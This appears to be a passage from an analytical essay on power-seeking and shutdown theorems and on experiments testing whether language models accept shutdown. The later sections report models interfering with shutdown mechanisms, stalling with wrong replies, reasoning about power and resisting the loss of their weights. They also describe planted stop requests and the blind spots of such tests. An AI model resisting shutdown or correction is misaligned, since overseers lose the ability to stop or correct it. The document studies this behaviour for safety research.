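|---|---|
| Takes the outcome with the highest reward | 3/4 |
| Takes the outcome with the lowest reward | 3/4 |
| Softmax choice among the four outcomes | 3/4 |
| Picks one of the four outcomes at random | 3/4 |
| Tosses a coin between the two actions | 1/2 |
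| Always accepts shutdown | 0 |

The first four rows agree because each rule treats all outcomes alike, so every outcome gets the same average share, and three of the four outcomes require staying on. The coin-tosser instead treats the two actions alike. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. The coin-tosser technically meets their definition, because it never favours shutdown and so has no such preference for a swap to reverse. The theorem's inequality, which has a factor of three, then holds trivially because both sides are zero.

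A noisy agent can fall between these cases. Suppose one of the four outcomes is worth 1 and the others 0, and the agent makes a softmax choice between the two actions, valuing each by the best outcome it allows. Averaged over the four ways to assign these values, the agent stays on 69 per cent of the time with β = 2 and only 51 per cent with β = 0.1. The theorem holds equally well for both agents, because it depends on how many assignments favour an action, not how strongly, and three of the four favour staying on for each agent.

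Whether a system is retargetable also depends on its abilities. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which a player explores a temple and collects objects. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, never learned to leave the first room, so no change of reward could have made it leave. A better explorer could reach either the key in the first room or a sword in another. If it stays for the key, it must value the key more, and swapping the two rewards would make it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive learning methods will be more retargetable, since methods are useful partly because people can direct them to many tasks.

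Retargetability suits a transfer argument much better than optimality does, because it is a respect R in which a real system can match the model exactly, and an analyst can look for it. The purchasing assistant is clearly retargetable between orders, because it switches suppliers when the manager asks for speed instead of a low price. But it could change its orders freely and still accept every shutdown, like the agent in the last row of the table. To find out whether it does, the office could put different rewards for the four outcomes into the instructions and record how often the assistant stays on. A rate near 3/4 would suggest that it chooses by outcomes, but wouldn't show that it chooses well, since an agent that minimises reward has the same rate.

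The analyst also has to identify what the system can be retargeted between. In a game where four of the five opening moves are fatal, an agent that is retargetable between outcomes tends to take the safe move, because most outcomes can be reached only through it. An agent that is retargetable only between moves tends to take a fatal one. A language model that has learned to prefer certain kinds of reply, without regard to their effects, would be more like the second agent. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their conclusion is less worrying for such agents, and that it doesn't apply to agents that aren't retargetable at all.

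### What symmetry over goals leaves out

Relaxing optimality lowered the rate in the example from 3/4 to 1/2 at worst, as long as the agent responded to rewards or ignored the options' contents. If the rewards aren't symmetric, however, the rate can take any value. For example, if training gave 99 per cent of systems goals that rank an authorised shutdown highest, optimal versions of them would stay on in only 1 per cent of cases. The result therefore depends mostly on symmetry, and nobody has shown that training distributes goals symmetrically.

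Thorstad (2026) makes this objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, arguing that an agent acts on the goals it has, so the behaviour of agents with permuted goals is relevant only if the agent could easily have had those goals. Thorstad considers a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the person's options increases the number of permuted value functions that favour a crime, but it does little to make the person more likely to commit one.

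He also reverses the theorem's conclusion by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states that the agent can move between but never leave. With nine such states, his example has twelve final outcomes, and the highest reward falls within Dreamland in 9/12 of the assignments. Most optimal agents would then choose to enter Dreamland and so cut themselves off from the world. Defenders of the theorem could accept this result, but then designers would have an easy remedy for shutdown avoidance. If they instead reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all nine states as much the same, they give up the assumption that every outcome counts equally.

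The second answer is more plausible, and it shows that the count depends on how the modeller divides the outcomes. Weisberg's similarity score had the same problem, since it rose when the analyst split one attribute into five. But it would be a mistake to replace symmetry with confidence that training produces good goals. Thorstad expects a superintelligent system with decent training data to learn that disempowering humanity is worse than shutting down. That is also a claim about training, and the video-game agent that ignored the coin shows that a system can learn a goal its designers never intended. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but warn that rewards without bad incentives may be hard to find.

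Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, keeps both the symmetry and the expected-utility maximiser. He uses a symmetric distribution over utility functions to represent ignorance about an agent's final goals. In his framework, power is useful for most goals, but an agent's options often cannot be ranked by power, which limits what the framework can predict.

For example, suppose each outcome either satisfies the agent's goal or doesn't. One option lets the agent choose between two outcomes. The other depends on a coin flip. Heads lets the agent choose among nine other outcomes, and tails gives it a single outcome with no choice. If each outcome has a 90 per cent chance of being satisfactory, the first option succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the second 95 per cent. If the chance is 10 per cent, the first succeeds 19 per cent of the time and the second about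 36 per cent. Both distributions are symmetric, but they favour different options, so someone who doesn't know how demanding the agent's goal is can't tell which option gives it the better chance of success. Tarsney thinks the prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This may include the systems that worry people most, but it doesn't include a purchasing assistant.

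### The off-switch game

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published a model in which an ideal agent has a reason to keep its off switch working. In their off-switch game, an AI's goal is to satisfy a human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to allow it.

Say the action is worth +10 or −6 to the human with equal probability. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. A human who knows the value and never errs will allow the action when it is worth +10 and stop it otherwise, so deferring is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability q in either case, deferring is worth

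0.5 × (1 − q) × 10 − 0.5 × q × 6 = 5 − 8q.

This is greater than 2 when q is below 0.375, so the ideal agent defers even to someone who is wrong a third of the time.

The prediction also holds when the AI makes some errors. If it misjudges the value of acting and the value of deferring by at most e each, the estimated difference between them shrinks by at most 2e, so it still defers if 3 − 8q is greater than 2e. When q is 0.1, this means it still defers if each error is less than 1.1. The near-optimality bound gives a similar result for an agent that occasionally chooses at random. Deferring is better by 2.2, so if the agent's expected loss is at most 0.11, it fails to defer at most 5 per cent of the time.

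The prediction is much less secure if the AI is overconfident. If it gives the action a probability p of being worth +10, deferring beats acting by

6(1 − p) − 4pq − 6q.

At p = 0.5 this is 3 − 8q, as before. At p = 0.95, deferring is better only if the human errs less than about 3 per cent of the time, and at p = 0.99 only if the human errs less than 0.6 per cent. So an AI could calculate perfectly and still bypass the human because its beliefs were wrong. Andrews and Sarkar found that language models' probabilities can shift with irrelevant details in a prompt, so the comparison with an ideal agent is weaker for their beliefs than for their calculations.

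Sven Neth gives two more reasons for doubt in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). An AI might not value learning what the human prefers, and even if it does, it might not be certain of learning the human's actual preferences. An agent that maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule never expects free information to make it worse off, but this guarantee can fail if either condition is missing. An agent averse to unknown odds, as one small model seemed to be in the tests by Tak and colleagues, may sometimes turn down free information. Neth's second reason corresponds to a larger q in the calculation, because a person who presses the switch in a hurry reveals little about what they want.

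The original game also assumes that the human knows at least as much as the AI. Andrew Garber and colleagues drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) and find that even an AI helping a perfectly rational human sometimes avoids shutdown. Suppose an action is worth +6 or −10 with equal probability, and only the AI can tell which. The average is −2, so a human relying on it will always stop the action. When the AI knows the action is worth +6, it gains 6 by going ahead and nothing by deferring. If the two had agreed that the AI would propose only good actions, the human could infer from a proposal that the action was good, and the AI would lose nothing by deferring. But Garber and colleagues also find that limited communication can make the AI defer less, because it makes new strategies worthwhile.

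The incentive to defer survives moderate errors in calculation but depends heavily on the information each side has. To predict whether the purchasing assistant will defer, the analyst would need to know how reliable the assistant estimates the manager to be and how confident it is in its own choice, neither of which is a measure of rationality.

### Near misses of the shutdown theorems

Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) is about designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved three theorems which suggest that agents satisfying some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button gets pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. One of the theorems shows that the more an agent cares about the future, the more it will give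 up now for that influence.

The role of completeness and transitivity is easiest to see with three possible courses of events:

- A: the assistant buys the part for €44 and then shuts down.
- B: it buys the part for €40 and then shuts down.
- C: it stays on and places further orders.

Suppose a useful assistant prefers B to A, two outcomes in which it keeps running, and that in a third outcome, C, it shuts down. It can't be indifferent between C and both of the others, because transitivity would then make it indifferent between A and B. Completeness rules out a preferential gap, so the assistant must strictly prefer C to one of the others, or one of them to C. Either way, it has a preference about shutting down. If it also prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better, as Thornley assumes, it has a reason to make someone more or less likely to press the shutdown button.

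Real agents may satisfy these conditions only approximately. Suppose an agent values the three courses in euros, and B is worth €4 more to it than A. The value of C must then differ from that of A or B by at least €2, so the agent would pay up to €0.20 to change the chance of the corresponding shutdown by ten percentage points. If the agent ignores differences up to some threshold, however, its indifference becomes intransitive. With a threshold of €2, it could value C exactly halfway between A and B, ignore both differences, and still act on the €4 difference between A and B. It couldn't ignore both differences if the threshold were any lower. The conclusion therefore holds for small violations of transitivity but not for large ones, and how large a violation must be depends on how much the agent cares about the price.

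Near-completeness gives no such protection. If 200 courses of events end in shutdown and one doesn't, there are 20,100 pairs to compare. An agent could rank the 200 against each other but have a preferential gap between each of them and the one without shutdown. It would then rank 99 per cent of the pairs and still have no preference about shutting down. To apply the theorem to the assistant, the analyst therefore has to test the specific comparisons that the proof uses, in a format that allows for gaps.

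Thornley bases a proposal on this weakness of the theorem. He recommends training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, with gaps between those of different lengths. This deliberately violates completeness, so such an agent isn't ideal, but it is still a precise theoretical model. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to navigate grid worlds. They reduced the reward when an agent kept choosing the same length, and the agents learned to vary the length at random while still pursuing their goal within each one. Carissa Cullen and colleagues extended the approach to language models in 2026.

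When a model serves as a design, engineers try to make the trained system resemble it, but they still have to check how close they came. An agent that chooses the shorter course 60 per cent of the time may have no preference between the two lengths and only a slight habit of choosing the shorter one, or it may mildly prefer to shut down. Offering it a small reward to change the odds would help to distinguish these cases. If it accepts the reward equally readily whichever length becomes more likely, it probably has no preference between them. If it gives up some of its own reward to get the shorter course, it prefers that course.

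### How language models respond to shutdown requests

In experiments, language models have behaved in ways that resemble the avoidance these theorems predict. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave models a simple task in an environment that contained a shutdown mechanism. Some models interfered with the mechanism while trying to finish the task, sometimes despite an explicit instruction not to. An ideal agent that wanted only to complete the task would have a reason to do the same.

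How often the models interfered, however, depended on how clear and strong the instruction to allow shutdown was. This is compatible with goal-directed behaviour, because a clear instruction can make compliance part of the goal. Models also obeyed the instruction less when it was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. That is harder to explain as optimisation, because the placement doesn't change the consequences of shutting down, and developers generally train models to give the system prompt more authority.

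A model may also ignore a shutdown request because it doubts who sent it. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) address this by letting the model check a digital signature. They inserted a shutdown request into recorded sessions of agents working on software and collected the next response. They tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 sessions, for a total of 63,000 tests. Two of the three sets of sessions came from the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and the third, SWE-chat, came from real developers' conversations.

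The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. The open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench. In earlier runs without signatures, it had failed to comply 47.5 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 went from 23 per cent without signatures to zero with them. Doubt about authority probably explains part of this drop, but the new instructions also listed the available responses, which could explain some of it too.

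An agent can be wrong to comply with a request to stop. Biyani and colleagues planted such requests in the data that models read during a task, where an agent ought to ignore them. When the models had no way to check the sender, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 planted requests, and Qwen 3.8 27B stopped for none. An evaluator who looked only at planted requests would rate Qwen the safest model in the group, although it resisted real requests the most on that benchmark.

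The reasons given for not complying also varied. On SWE-chat, about 26 per cent of the non-compliant responses put the task first, which fits the ideal-agent account. In another 18 per cent, the model accepted the request but then sent the wrong reply, which postpones shutdown. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was suspicion of the request. In a few responses, the model treated a warning about the computing budget as a deadline and tried to work faster. A stated reason may not be the actual cause, but given these differences, we can't safely count every failure to stop as an attempt to survive.

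Timing provides a check on the incentive account that doesn't rely on the models' statements. An agent that wants to finish has most to gain from a short delay when little work remains. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent in the earliest tenth of the session to 1.2 per cent in the last, which gives the account some support. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked at 4.5 per cent near the middle and fell to 1.9 per cent at the end, while responses that called the request suspicious became rarer. Changing levels of suspicion explain much of that rise and fall.

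### Training on rewards and answers about power

If optimal agents tend to seek power, and reinforcement learning moves a model towards optimality, one might expect power-seeking to increase during training. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for this trend in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a model whose developers released copies from many stages of training. At each stage, the model answered the same 76 prompts about situations like an impending shutdown or a chance to hide its behaviour. Another language model judged whether each answer showed power-seeking reasoning.

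After training on example answers, 25.0 per cent of the model's answers showed such reasoning. After further training on pairs of better and worse answers, the figure was 38.2 per cent. The model then went through reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program could verify, as in mathematics and coding. The rate reached 46.1 per cent at step 200 of this stage, then fell to 11.8 per cent in the final model. In a larger version of the model, which the researchers tested only before and after reinforcement learning, the rate fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent.

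Most of the increase happened before reinforcement learning began. The peak is one of several measurements between 34 and 41 per cent, each based on 76 prompts and with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The later fall is better supported, since 13 prompts stopped producing such answers and only three started to. The p-value for this comparison is 0.015 in the paper's abstract and 0.009 in its results, both significant by the usual standard. A second judge agreed with the first on 69 per cent of answers on average and on only 55 per cent at the peak, so the absolute rates are uncertain.

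These results count against the simple idea that more training on rewards means more talk of power, but they don't refute the theorems. A reward for correct mathematics depends on the answer, not on whether the model survives or acquires resources, so the model may face no choice between outcomes that a different reward would change. The prompts also asked for text, and a model that writes about avoiding shutdown might not try to avoid it when it can. Training may also have made the model less likely to express such reasoning without changing how it would act. For the same reasons, a steady rise in talk of power wouldn't have confirmed the theorems.

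### When a matching observation supports the model

An observation supports a model to the extent that it is more likely if the model is right than if the alternatives are. Suppose an assistant has an 80 per cent chance of ignoring a stop request during an unfinished task if the incentive account is right, and a 70 per cent chance if it misreads such requests instead. Seeing it ignore the request multiplies the odds in favour of the incentive account by only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14.

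The analyst learns more by changing the incentive. If the task is already complete, the chance that the assistant ignores the request might be 5 per cent under the incentive account but still 70 per cent under the other. If the assistant then complies, the odds in favour of the incentive account rise by a factor of 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. The analyst should also change the wording while keeping the consequences the same. If the wording has a large effect, that would favour explanations based on habit, misreading or the model's training text.

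Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, provide evidence for an explanation of this last kind. They trained five open-weight models on plain statements about what the word "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, its running process or its goals, with no preferences or value judgements included. Each model became more likely to resist the ending of whatever it had learned to identify with, while its attitude to the other things hardly changed. A model might therefore resist losing its weights because of how its training described it, without reasoning that survival would serve some further goal. In the power-seeking theorems, by contrast, survival matters only for the outcomes it makes possible.

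To test whether a model resists shutdown to finish its task or to preserve itself, an analyst could tell it that an identical copy will finish the task whether or not it stops. An agent concerned only with the task would lose its reason to resist. A model that identified with its own running process would still have a reason, unless it also regarded the copy as itself. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) has a small model choose between continuing and stopping, and treats a preference for continuing as a response within the benchmark that doesn't demonstrate a goal of self-preservation.

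An assistant that defers to the manager, as in the off-switch game, may do so because it is uncertain what the manager wants, as the game assumes, or because its training rewarded obedience. To find out which, the office could tell the assistant that the manager has already confirmed a particular order, and that the person now holding the switch makes many mistakes. In the game, deferring then loses its advantage. An assistant that still deferred would be behaving well, but the office could no longer use the game to explain its deference or to expect it in other situations.

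A lack of resistance is also weak evidence when a test leaves out the conditions the theorem describes. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, the request had already arrived, so a model that would have persuaded its operator never to send one would count as fully compliant. The models were also pursuing goals from their instructions, so the tests provide little evidence about a system that acquired its own goal in training, which is the case the power-seeking theorems were mainly meant to address.
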